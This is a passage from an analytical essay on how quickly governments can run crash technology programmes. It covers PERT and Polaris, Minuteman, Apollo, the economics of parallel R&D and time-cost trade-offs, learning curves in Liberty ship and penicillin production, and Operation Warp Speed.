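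*When Project Management Meets Design Theory* contrasts Polaris, which kept tight control of the design, with the Manhattan Project, which pursued several approaches in parallel. The contrast is mostly fair, since the Polaris engineers had a much clearer idea of what they were building. But Polaris also explored alternatives where the technology was uncertain. In 1957 an outside panel warned that problems with the new fuel might appear only late in testing, and the Navy paid for a competing family of fuels.

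### Did PERT make Polaris fast?

Polaris is famous among managers for the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, which the Special Projects Office developed with the consultancy Booz Allen and the missile's builder, Lockheed. Planners draw a project as a network, with lines joining each task to the tasks that depend on it. For every task, engineers give an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The expected time is then:

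(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If the three estimates are 4, 6 and 14 weeks, the expected time is 7 weeks. A computer adds up the times along every chain of tasks. The longest chain is the critical path, and managers must shorten it to finish sooner.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky concluded in his 1972 history of the Polaris programme that PERT had nothing directly to do with its technical success. In his interviews, quoted by Laufer and Russell (2014), no contractor executive said he had used the PERT data, and most assumed that the Navy's engineers had. The engineers, the programme evaluators and the Navy's representatives at the factories each thought that someone else had used it. Many people still credit PERT with the speed of Polaris, including Chao (2026) in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*.

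Sapolsky argued that the charts and computers also convinced Congress and the Pentagon that Raborn had everything under control, which kept auditors away and protected his funds. The Navy seems to have admitted this in private. According to Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (1990), someone at the Polaris office told visiting Air Force advisers that managers already knew their own schedules and problems, but that PERT was exceptionally valuable in dealing with Congress.

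In the same conversation, Enright, who had planned missile work at the Martin company, partly defended PERT because it forced people to think through how tasks depended on each other. Hamilton found it more useful for making a plan than for controlling the work afterwards. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, accepts Sapolsky's findings and adds that such tools can help different groups coordinate and make the future seem predictable.

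Although nobody used PERT to set a schedule for Polaris, it may also have saved time by protecting the program from cuts, a benefit its inventors did not advertise. Officials cut funding and overtime for Schriever's missiles in 1956 and 1957 because they thought the missiles cost too much. No one has measured how much PERT helped Polaris avoid similar cuts, and the program's top national priority and public fear after Sputnik may also have protected it.

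### Minuteman

Minuteman used solid fuel, so it needed no fuelling before launch and could wait for years in a small underground silo. Its development benefited from earlier work. Polaris engineers had already worked on the same fuels and on ways of steering a solid-fuelled rocket, and Schriever's organisation already existed.

Minuteman also changed how rockets were tested. Engineers had added engines and equipment to Atlas over several series of flights. The first Minuteman flew on 1 February 1961 with every stage and system working, and the test succeeded. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, no one had launched a new missile that way before. Engineers began digging the first silos in Montana the following month, according to Malmstrom Air Force Base's *The ICBM turns 60*. The first missile went on alert there during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. A later version is still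 in service, and its replacement, Sentinel, is taking far longer.

### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* (Haigh 2019) points out that NASA, the civilian space agency, then had 15 minutes of experience with people in space. It had not decided whether to send one large spacecraft or several parts to assemble in orbit.

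The United States was already developing a large rocket engine when Kennedy gave his speech. In 1955 the Air Force began studying what became the F-1, and in January 1959 NASA gave Rocketdyne a contract to develop it. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V. Wernher von Braun, who had led Germany's wartime rocket programme, was also already developing a smaller Saturn rocket for NASA, which first flew five months after the speech.

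Without this head start NASA would probably have missed the deadline. The F-1 first flew in November 1967, eight years and ten months after NASA signed the contract. If it had signed in May 1961 and development had taken as long, the Saturn V would have first flown in March 1970. More money might have shortened the work a little, and the engine was ready before some other parts of the rocket. But the burning fuel could become unstable and destroy the engine, and this problem was hard to solve quickly. Engineers spent years changing the design and testing it again, sometimes setting off small bombs inside a running engine to see if it recovered.

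NASA took more than a year to decide how to reach the Moon. One option was to land the whole spacecraft directly, which needed a rocket much larger than the Saturn V. Another was to launch two Saturn Vs and join their loads in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, argued for a third method, lunar orbit rendezvous. The main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts to the surface and back. Leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in lunar orbit saved enough weight for a single Saturn V to launch the mission.

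The objection to a rendezvous in lunar orbit was that two craft would have to find each other a quarter of a million miles from Earth, when nobody had yet done this even in Earth orbit. If they failed, the astronauts in the lander would die. Von Braun, who had favoured a rendezvous in Earth orbit, changed his mind in June 1962, and NASA announced its choice of lunar orbit in July. The decision spared NASA from developing a larger rocket. It also let one company build the main ship while another built the lander. NASA practised rendezvous on the two-man Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966.

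In 1963 an internal study put NASA's chance of landing by the deadline at about one in ten. George Mueller had just arrived to run human spaceflight, after working on Air Force missiles at the company that grew out of Ramo-Wooldridge. Von Braun's team planned to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones over later flights. Mueller ordered them to test everything together from the first flight, an approach called all-up testing. The Air Force also lent NASA Samuel Phillips, the general who had managed Minuteman, to direct Apollo.

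All-up testing removes most of the steps that a flight programme would otherwise take one after another, but a failure in the first stage can destroy the others before they have been tried. Von Braun's engineers disliked the idea. The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly in November 1967. On the second, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA fixed the faults on the ground and put three astronauts on the third, which took them around the Moon that December. The sixth Saturn V carried the crew that landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the end of the decade.

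NASA made the bolder choice in adopting lunar orbit rendezvous and all-up testing, and it probably could not have met the deadline without them. Haigh describes Apollo as technologically cautious, with von Braun insisting on small steps and NASA choosing the better-proven and more expensive solution. That description fits the parts and the long series of crewed flights that led up to the landing, but not these two decisions.

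Haigh puts the cost of Apollo at about $25 billion. A similar share of the American economy today would be around $600 billion. At the peak in the mid-1960s, about 400,000 people worked on Apollo, roughly one American in 500 and more than three times the peak workforce of the atomic bomb project. NASA's budget rose from less than $1 billion in 1961 to almost $6 billion in 1966, when it was about 4.4 per cent of federal spending.

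### The price of haste

Atlas went on alert before it was reliable. In November 1960, a year after the first alert, the Air Force began Golden Ram, an effort to find out why so many launches failed. According to the San Diego Air & Space Museum, it lasted nine months and ended only after five successful launches in a row, the last two by Air Force crews without help from Convair. The liquid fuel was also dangerous, and explosions during fuelling destroyed four Atlas silos.

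Atlas also had a short service life as a missile. All 13 squadrons were operational by Christmas 1962, two months after the first Minuteman went on alert. FAS's *SM-65 Atlas* records that the Air Force shipped the last missile away on 20 April 1965, so the newest squadrons served for little more than two years. The early missiles gave the United States something to deploy in 1959, when its leaders feared they were behind. The later ones are harder to justify, since the Air Force was still building Atlas silos after Minuteman had flown. The rocket improved with time, and versions of it launched satellites and astronauts until 2004. Of its 576 flights, 477 succeeded.

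The worst accident of the missile race happened at the main Soviet test range on 24 October 1960, as engineers prepared the first launch of the R-16, a successor to the R-7. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. When a fault appeared, he had the engineers repair the missile on the pad with its tanks full, and sat nearby to hurry them along. The second-stage engine fired and set off the fuel below it. The fire killed Nedelin and at least 73 others, and some estimates exceed 120. Draining the missile and starting again would have taken weeks, but after the accident the next R-16 did not fly until February 1961, more than three months later.

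In January 1967, fire swept through an Apollo capsule during a ground test and killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Investigators found poor wiring, a hatch the crew could not open in time and an atmosphere of pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns. Gene Kranz, a flight controller, told his team afterwards that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and had ignored problems they saw every day.

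NASA flew no astronauts for the next 20 months while it redesigned the capsule. The halt probably delayed the landing by much less than that, because the Saturn V made its first two flights during this time and the lander was so far behind schedule that it did not carry a crew until March 1969.

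## How much time can money and parallel work buy?

Economists began studying American weapons programmes during the missile race, and tried to work out how much a government pays for each month it saves. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer published the best-known answer in their 1962 book *The Weapons Acquisition Process*. Scherer (2011) recalls in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that they first heard the idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

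### The time-cost trade-off

The time-cost trade-off is the extra cost of finishing a given programme sooner. Peck and Scherer argued that managers can save time by hiring more skilled people, although each adds less than the last. They can also overlap tests, at the risk of missing something the earlier test would have taught them, or pay for several solutions at once. Sensible managers use the cheapest methods first, so each further month saved costs more than the one before, and the cost climbs steeply as the schedule approaches the shortest possible.

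How fast to go depends on what the finished weapon is worth. Let C(*T*) be the cost of finishing at time *T*, *v*(*t*) the yearly value of having the weapon at time *t*, and *r* the interest rate. The government should choose the *T* that maximises

∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t* − C(*T*)

where the integral runs from *T* to the last year in which the weapon is useful. At the best *T*, one more month off the schedule costs exactly what an extra month of use is worth. A weapon that might decide a war has a very high *v*, which justifies spending that would be absurd for a new transport aircraft.

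General Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, did not believe in the trade-off. At a meeting in the early 1960s he told Scherer that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was partly right, because a slow programme pays for its staff and buildings for longer. Peck and Scherer had already allowed for this overhead. In their curve, speeding up a very slow programme saves money at first, and the trade-off begins only when those savings run out.

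Most commercial projects may be slow enough that finishing sooner would cut their costs. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, analysed 459 oil and gas investments. They estimated that finishing a month sooner would have cut the average project's cost by $6.3 million, and that only 12 per cent would have cost more if hurried. However, oil companies are rarely in a race like the one for the atomic bomb. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects to build factories abroad with American technology, found that speed cost extra. The trade-off was steeper for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially, and most crash programmes involve both.

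The evidence from weapons programmes is weaker. Williamson (2014) reports in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes* that Peck and Scherer found a correlation of 0.57 between programmes' delays and their cost overruns, but later researchers disagreed about whether the link exists. Even a strong correlation would not test the trade-off between time and money, because unexpected technical trouble makes a programme both late and expensive. A proper test would run the same project at two speeds. Scherer (1966) accepted in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that this was almost never possible and worked from simple assumptions instead.

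### The mathematics of parallel approaches

Suppose a programme makes *n* independent attempts at a problem, each with probability *p* of success. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 3, this is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The second attempt adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success, the third 14 and the fourth 9. Lenfle reports that economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that attempts beyond the third or fourth add little. This rule holds only when each attempt has a fair chance of success. If *p* is 5 per cent, a programme needs 14 attempts to have a better than even chance of success.

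Scherer used this formula to calculate the price of haste. In one of his examples a manager has 60 possible approaches, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, which together give about a 95 per cent chance. Each costs $1,000 and takes one period, such as a year. The manager can try all 60 at once or try them in equal batches and stop after the first success. If *N* approaches costing *M* each are spread over *T* batches, and *q* = 1 − *p*, the expected cost is

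(*NM*/*T*) × (1 + *q*^(*N*/*T*) + *q*^(2*N*/*T*) + … + *q*^((*T*−1)*N*/*T*))

Every term after the first is the probability that all the earlier batches have failed and the manager has to pay for another.

| Batches | Approaches per batch | Expected periods to finish | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 4.2 | $21,100 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.4 | $23,800 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.8 | $26,700 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.5 | $29,700 |
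| 2 | 30 | 1.2 | $36,400 |
| 1 | 60 | 1.0 | $60,000 |

Cutting the number of batches from 12 to 6 costs about $1,500 for each period saved, while cutting it from two to one costs about $110,000. The cost of saving time also depends on how sure the manager wants to be of success. Running everything at once costs 1.4 times as much as spreading it over 25 periods if an even chance of success is enough, but 4.3 times as much if the manager wants a 99 per cent chance.

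Sometimes every attempt would succeed eventually, but nobody knows how long each will take. Suppose that no attempt can finish before an unavoidable delay *T*₀, and that the time after that is exponential with mean *m*. This means that an unfinished attempt is equally likely to succeed in any given month, however long it has already been running. The chance that one attempt is still unfinished *t* years after *T*₀ is e^(−*t*/*m*). The chance that all *n* are unfinished is e^(−*nt*/*m*), which is the same curve with mean *m*/*n*. The first success is therefore expected at

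*T*₀ + *m*/*n*

The next table uses *T*₀ = 2 years and *m* = 4 years. Its cost column assumes that each attempt costs the same per year and that all of them stop when one succeeds.

| Attempts | Expected time to first success | Cost, in years of one attempt | Extra cost per year saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 6 | – |
| 2 | 4 years | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 years | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 2.5 years | 20 | 16 |

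These figures follow the steep curve that Peck and Scherer described. The expected time stays above two years however many attempts the programme makes, and the cost of each year saved rises without limit as the expected time approaches two years.

The exponential assumption suits a search, in which one team may get lucky early, but not construction. If the work after the delay takes between three and a half and four and a half years, with every length in that range equally likely, one attempt still takes six years on average. But eight parallel attempts would save less than five months, compared with three and a half years in the table.

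Both formulas also assume that an extra attempt does not weaken the others. If a government divides one group of scientists into three teams, each team may be less likely to succeed than the whole group. If the whole group had a 40 per cent chance, at least one of the three teams is still more likely to succeed than the whole group if each has at least a 16 per cent chance.

### Attempts that fail together

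Attempts often share a weakness. Suppose that each of several attempts still has a 40 per cent chance of success, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a shared problem makes them all fail. If the problem does not arise, each attempt has a 57 per cent chance of success.

| Attempts | Chance of success if independent | Chance of success with the shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% |
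| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 | 87% | 68% |
| 8 | 98% | 70% |

With the shared risk, the chance of success cannot exceed 70 per cent. A manager who wrongly assumes the attempts are independent would think that eight of them had reduced the risk of failure to 2 per cent, when it was 30 per cent.

Shared delays reduce the time savings in the same way. Suppose half of the four-year average in the earlier example is spent waiting for something all the attempts need, such as a scarce material. The expected time becomes 4 + 2/*n* years, and eight attempts take 4.25 years instead of 2.5. The Soviet bomb project had this problem in 1945, because a second reactor design would not have produced more uranium.

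People working together may also share mistaken ideas. Scherer warned in 1966 that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to follow the approach its senior experts favour. His example was the Air Force's early preference for protecting warheads with a heat sink, a mass of metal that absorbs the heat of re-entry. Even separate organisations may have the same ideas, because many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out. Kesapradist simulated product development in *A model for exploration of factors affecting parallel research and development strategies* and found that the variety of the alternatives mattered as well as their number.

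### When parallel work pays

The RAND economist Richard Nelson concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that the case for government funding of parallel approaches was clearest when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

In 1961 he published an example about a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and finish a good design if any of them reveals one. Scherer later added the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good design.

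| Strategy | Expected cost, millions of dollars | Expected time, months |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| Up to two prototypes, one after another | 84.0 | 62.8 |
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 |

In Nelson's calculation, building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs $10 million but raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 per cent, which saves $12 million on average in later development. The third prototype costs about $0.7 million for each month it saves, the fourth $2.2 million and the fifth $4.8 million. Nelson assumed that a month was worth $1 million to the Air Force, so three prototypes were best.

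This result depends on cheap prototypes. If each prototype cost $30 million, even adding a second would cost $2.5 million per month saved, and the Air Force should build only one at a time. Nelson also thought that a government with plenty of time should do more background research before starting development.

Managers need to estimate these costs and probabilities before they can choose. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) studied real projects and simulated the decision on a computer. It concluded that managers could collect the necessary data and that ignoring it was expensive. *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects* (Abernathy, 1971) examined 21 projects and found that fairly slow learning best explained managers' choices and the results. A team that learns slowly which approach is best has to pay for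 the alternatives for longer.

A government can try approaches in rounds, with several attempts running at once in each round. In 2011 Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a problem on which each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success. The most profitable single-round plan used 108 attempts and had a 66 per cent chance of success. The most profitable two-round plan allowed for up to 174 attempts and had an 83 per cent chance, but took five months longer on average. Two rounds were substantially more profitable than one, but adding a third or fourth made little further difference. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin criticised the "crash program" mentality in energy research for a similar reason in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. They argued that governments should treat research funding as a series of decisions, so that early results can change later ones.

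### The limit from serial steps

The two-year delay in the exponential example is a serial step. If serial steps take up a share *s* of a programme's schedule, and the government does everything else *k* times faster, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*s*. If serial steps fill 30 per cent of the schedule, the programme can go at most 3.3 times faster, even if all the other work takes no time. Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. A ten-year programme with three years of serial steps would take 6.5 years if the other work went twice as fast, 3.7 years if it went ten times as fast, and never less than three.

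Planners of ordinary projects face the same limit. *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) described a method that uses the same kind of network as PERT but gives every activity a cost as well as a time. A computer then finds the cheapest schedule for each possible finishing date. Suppose an engine takes 20 months and a hull takes 18, and assembly needs both. Saving the first two months requires spending money only on the engine. After that, saving each further month requires spending on both, which is another reason costs rise more steeply near the minimum time.

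Governments can skip some serial steps if they accept more risk. All-up testing, for example, removed most of the steps planned for the Saturn V. But nobody could shorten the time that samples of the *Nautilus* fuel had to spend in a reactor, so accepting more risk can reduce the share *s* but cannot bring it to zero.

### Brooks's argument about late projects

Hiring more people can even delay a project. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, made this argument about software in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Experienced staff have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, somebody has to divide the tasks again, and more people have to keep each other informed. Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from 45 to 190.

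For example, suppose that 10 people have two months of work left, or 20 person-months, and their manager adds five more people. The newcomers need two months of training, and each takes up half the time of one experienced colleague. In those two months the team completes only 15 person-months of work. All 15 people then need another ten days to finish the rest, so the project ends ten days late. If the team had had six months of work left, adding the same five people would have ended the project a month early. In this example, new staff help only when more than three months of work remain, without counting the time lost to extra communication.

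Weapons designers have made similar complaints. Acquisition Talk's *Discovering where programs are on the productivity-to-team-size curve* (2022) quotes Bill McLean, who invented the Sidewinder missile, telling Congress in 1971 that every project has a best size, beyond which it costs more without producing more. He added that nobody knows whether a project is above or below that size, because its managers always want more people. He suggested an experiment in which competing programmes were funded at a ratio of ten to one.

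Brooks's argument applies best to work that is hard to divide. It applies much less when newcomers can copy a finished design on their own, as when Groves had an outside firm build 21 copies of the Navy's uranium plant in 1944.

### Concurrency and rework

When stages overlap and the earlier one changes, people have to redo some of the later work. Suppose a government starts building a factory 12 months early, and a design change would add 18 months of rework. With a 30 per cent chance of such a change, the early start saves 6.6 months on average. If the chance is more than two in three, the government should expect to lose time.

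That chance rises quickly with the number of unsettled parts. If a ship has 10 such parts, and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying as designed, the chance that none of them changes is only 35 per cent. One change can also cause others. Birchler, Groo and Christle (2009), in *Design Build Concurrency*, give the example of a combat system that turns out to need more computing power. The computers then need more space and cooling, so engineers have to redesign several areas of the ship. A late part can also delay the ship by longer than the part itself was late, which planners often overlook. If the shipyard needs ice-free water, a delay of a few days can turn into two or three months.

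Planners can reduce the danger by starting with the parts that depend least on unfinished work. Rickover could build much of *Nautilus* before its reactor had run because he had kept the hull conventional. Waiting also creates problems, because skilled teams break up during a gap and components can go out of production before the design is complete. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988) adds that a shorter programme can have lower overheads.

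Birchler and colleagues found no statistical link between cost growth and the overlap of development and production in major American weapons programmes. In one comparison, programmes that had planned very little overlap did worse than those that had planned a lot. This is weak evidence that overlap is safe, because the researchers measured it by whether development and production money was authorised in the same years. That measure doesn't distinguish a ship with an unfinished hull design from one with a few unfinished engine-room parts. IPA (2025), a consultancy that studies industrial projects, describes an oil company that planned to skip several reviews to meet an aggressive target date. The company's team recognised that the incomplete early work would probably make the later stages longer and more expensive, and IPA used similar completed projects to estimate by how much.

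### Where real programmes differ from the models

The models assume that managers know their options and roughly how likely each is to work. Pich, Loch and De Meyer show in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* that ordinary planning methods also require a team to foresee every event that could seriously affect the result. A team that cannot do this has to make new plans as it learns, or pursue several candidates until the best one becomes clear. The Manhattan Project's leaders did both. The formulas also treat attempts as separate, so they understate the value of attempts that can later be combined, as the project's uranium plants were.

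The formula overstates the value of money when expertise is scarce, because it assumes each extra attempt is as good as the last. Los Alamos could not have hired a second John von Neumann. At some point, additional funding pays for weaker teams or divides the same few experts among more attempts.

The formulas also count any success as good enough. In practice some solutions are better than others, which favours running attempts at the same time because the manager may then have several successes to choose from. Scherer calculated that 50 attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success and a 10 per cent chance of producing five or more.

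Finally, a government gets the savings in the models only if it stops the other attempts once one succeeds. That is hard when each attempt has its own contractors, military service and supporters in Congress. For example, the Pentagon kept both Thor and Jupiter.

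## How fast can a state go from a working design to large numbers?

Once one approach works, a government may still have to make thousands of copies. For most technologies, inventing and producing are separate jobs, and either can take longer. They were nearly the same job for the atomic bomb, because the plants that made material for the first bomb went on to make it for later ones.

During the Second World War, the United States reduced malaria among its troops with atabrine, a drug that factories could already make, because developing a better one took too long. Soldiers disliked atabrine's side effects, so the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency through which Vannevar Bush ran the government's wartime research, helped search for a replacement. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but the best new drug, chloroquine, came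 too late for the war, as Gross and Sampat note in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021). Meanwhile, tests showed that atabrine was safe and effective, commanders ordered their troops to take it, and malaria cases fell sharply in 1944.

The second programme was for penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered its effect on bacteria in 1928, but according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, chemists could not make enough of it even for a clinical trial until the early 1940s.

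Production can also cost far more than research. OSRD authorised about $105 million of radar research contracts from 1943 onwards, while the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar by 1945. The physicists developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had expected to hand companies a working model to copy. But few companies had enough experience to do this, and hundreds of subcontractors needed specifications, test equipment and training.

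### Liberty ships

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. These slow cargo ships required almost no invention. The design came from Britain, and the government chose an old type of steam engine because the makers of modern turbines were busy with warships.

The first Liberty ship, *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery in 1941. The fastest, *Robert E. Peary*, took seven days in November 1942, and its builders launched the hull less than five days after laying the keel. This was a publicity stunt for which the yard had assembled large sections beforehand, so the record measures only how quickly workers could join them.

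The average build time for a Liberty ship is more useful. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* puts it at about 85 days in 1943, when the yards delivered 3.4 ships a day. Popular histories often give 42 days for the programme's best period, but such figures depend on whether build time is measured to launch or to delivery.

To deliver 3.4 ships a day at 85 days each, the yards needed about 290 ships under construction at once. At *Patrick Henry*'s pace, the same output would have required about 830. The yards did much of the work in large workshops well away from the water and used cranes to bring the finished sections to the slipway, which freed each slipway sooner for the next ship.

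### The learning curve

The learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit as the number of units already built grows. The engineer T. P. Wright described it in 1936, after noticing that aircraft took less labour as a factory built more of them. If each doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by 20 per cent, and the first unit takes *L*₁ hours, then unit number *n* takes

*L*₁ × *n*^(log₂ 0.8), or about *L*₁ × *n*^(−0.32)

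Suppose the first unit takes 1,000 hours.

| Unit number | Hours for that unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 640 |
| 8 | 512 |
| 16 | 410 |
| 32 | 328 |
| 64 | 262 |

The first 20 per cent saving requires building one more unit, while the last in the table requires 32 more. Savings therefore come quickly at first and then more slowly, unless production keeps accelerating.

The curve also means that a government can finish sooner by spreading production across several yards, but only by using more labour. One yard building all 64 units uses about 23,900 hours of labour. Eight yards building eight each use about 42,800 hours, or 79 per cent more, if they learn nothing from one another. If each has the same workforce as the single yard, they finish about four and a half times sooner. This is one form of the time-cost trade-off, and yards can reduce the extra labour by sharing what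 they learn.

When output grows, experience is rarely the only thing that changes. American factories made about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. In those years the industry went from handwork to mass production, so its workers had better tools as well as more practice.

The same objection applies to the Liberty ships. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records to measure the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. His estimates of the learning rate changed when he included the new investment, and he found that part of the measured productivity gain came from lower quality.

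In the table, labour falls from 1,000 hours to 410 over the first 16 units, or 20 per cent per doubling. If new cranes alone would have cut it to 800, experience explains only the fall from 800 to 410, which is 15 per cent per doubling. A planner who assumed 20 per cent for a factory with no new cranes would overestimate how fast its labour would fall. In American war production as a whole, experience seems to explain only about half of the fall in costs. The rest came with time, regardless of how much was produced.

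The loss of quality was sometimes serious, because cracks could spread across the welded joints of a hull. Naval Gazing attributes the cracks to design flaws and poor welding, and says minor changes to the design essentially fixed the problem. Accepting some bad hulls was probably still the right choice while submarines were sinking so many ships.

### Penicillin

Shipbuilders could repeat a known process faster, but making penicillin in large quantities required a new process. At Oxford, scientists grew the mould in hundreds of small vessels. The drug was so scarce that doctors extracted it from patients' urine to reuse it.

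In June 1941 Howard Florey and Norman Heatley of the Oxford team took the penicillin mould to the United States. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer suggested growing it in corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, and yields rose enormously. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that a strain from a mouldy cantaloupe produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Companies then replaced small vessels with industrial fermentation tanks.

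American companies already knew how to grow moulds in large vats. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* notes that Pfizer had begun making citric acid for the food industry this way in 1919. Britain had discovered penicillin but could not match American production. *Alexander Fleming* mentions shortages of workers and raw materials, and air raids.

Ten days after Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the heads of several drug companies agreed to work with the government and each other, according to MIT Technology Review. More than 20 companies eventually took part. Officials helped them get scarce equipment and waived antitrust rules so they could share technical information. The annual figures below come from HistoryNet, and the last column assumes a million units per patient, a wartime rule of thumb.

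| Year | American output, billions of units | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,633 | 1.6 million |
| 1945 | 7,052 | 7.1 million |

Penicillin output rose 78-fold in one year and more than fourfold in the next. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. By the Normandy landings of June 1944, two and a half years after the companies' agreement, there was enough penicillin for all the Allied wounded.

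In the spring of 1943 the Army agreed to buy 150 million units of penicillin a week, more than the industry could make. TIME's *Penicillin Production* reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, so output in May 1943 was about 90 million units a week. A company that built a plant could be fairly sure of selling everything it made.

OSRD also paid for attempts to make penicillin chemically, without mould. Bush and others originally thought this was the best way to produce large quantities, but the chemists did not succeed during the war. The attempt may even have delayed production by fermentation, the method that worked, because companies hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could make worthless. Parallel approaches can cause this kind of delay whenever private firms must invest in one of them.

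### Operation Warp Speed

Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. On 9 February Peter Navarro, an economic adviser at the White House, called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, with several candidates and funding that could be shifted between them. The American government formally launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May. Its goal was to develop and approve a vaccine and deliver hundreds of millions of doses by the end of the year, although no vaccine had taken less than four years to develop.

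Much of the science already existed. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus, so its designers need only the virus's genetic sequence. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it caused less inflammation. Research on MERS, a related disease, had shown how to keep the coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Moderna, an American company, settled its design within days of seeing the sequence and gave a volunteer the first dose on 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began.

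Warp Speed supported eight vaccines, six of them publicly. It looked for candidates that could enter trials in 2020 and soon be made in quantity. It also spread them across platforms, the general methods by which vaccines work. Of the six, two used mRNA, two used a viral vector (a harmless virus that carries a gene from the dangerous one), and two contained a protein made in a factory.

| Vaccine | Platform | American authorisation | Time since the sequence |
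|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | December 2020 | 11 months |
| Moderna | mRNA | December 2020 | 11 months |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | February 2021 | 13 months |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2022 | 30 months |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | None | – |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | None | – |

Backing two companies on each platform protected the programme against one company's mistakes, and backing several platforms protected it against a flaw in any one platform. If the mRNA vaccines had failed, the United States would have waited only two months longer for its first vaccine, though it would have had far fewer doses.

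The large trials had to produce results before the vaccines could be authorised. Pfizer and Moderna each gave tens of thousands of volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, then had to wait until enough of them caught the virus. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Money could not shorten the wait, but rising infections that autumn brought the results sooner. Pfizer announced success on 9 November, and the US regulator authorised its vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

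Companies normally wait for trial results before manufacturing on a large scale. Warp Speed paid them to build capacity and make doses while the trials were running, and would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed. This risked money but not patients, because regulators still had to see the results before the public could receive a dose.

The government also promised to buy doses at a set price if a vaccine succeeded. Pfizer accepted only this kind of help from Washington, a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, and it finished first. But Pfizer could afford to take the risk itself, and its partner BioNTech had money from the German government, so Pfizer's success doesn't show that the other payments were unnecessary. Moderna had never brought a product to market and probably needed the money in advance.

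Most of the money went through a small federal agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. By April 2021 its Covid contracts came to $26.5 billion, according to Gross and Sampat, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. The vaccine contracts therefore cost around $20 billion, or 0.1 per cent of a year's GDP, compared with 0.8 per cent for the Manhattan Project.

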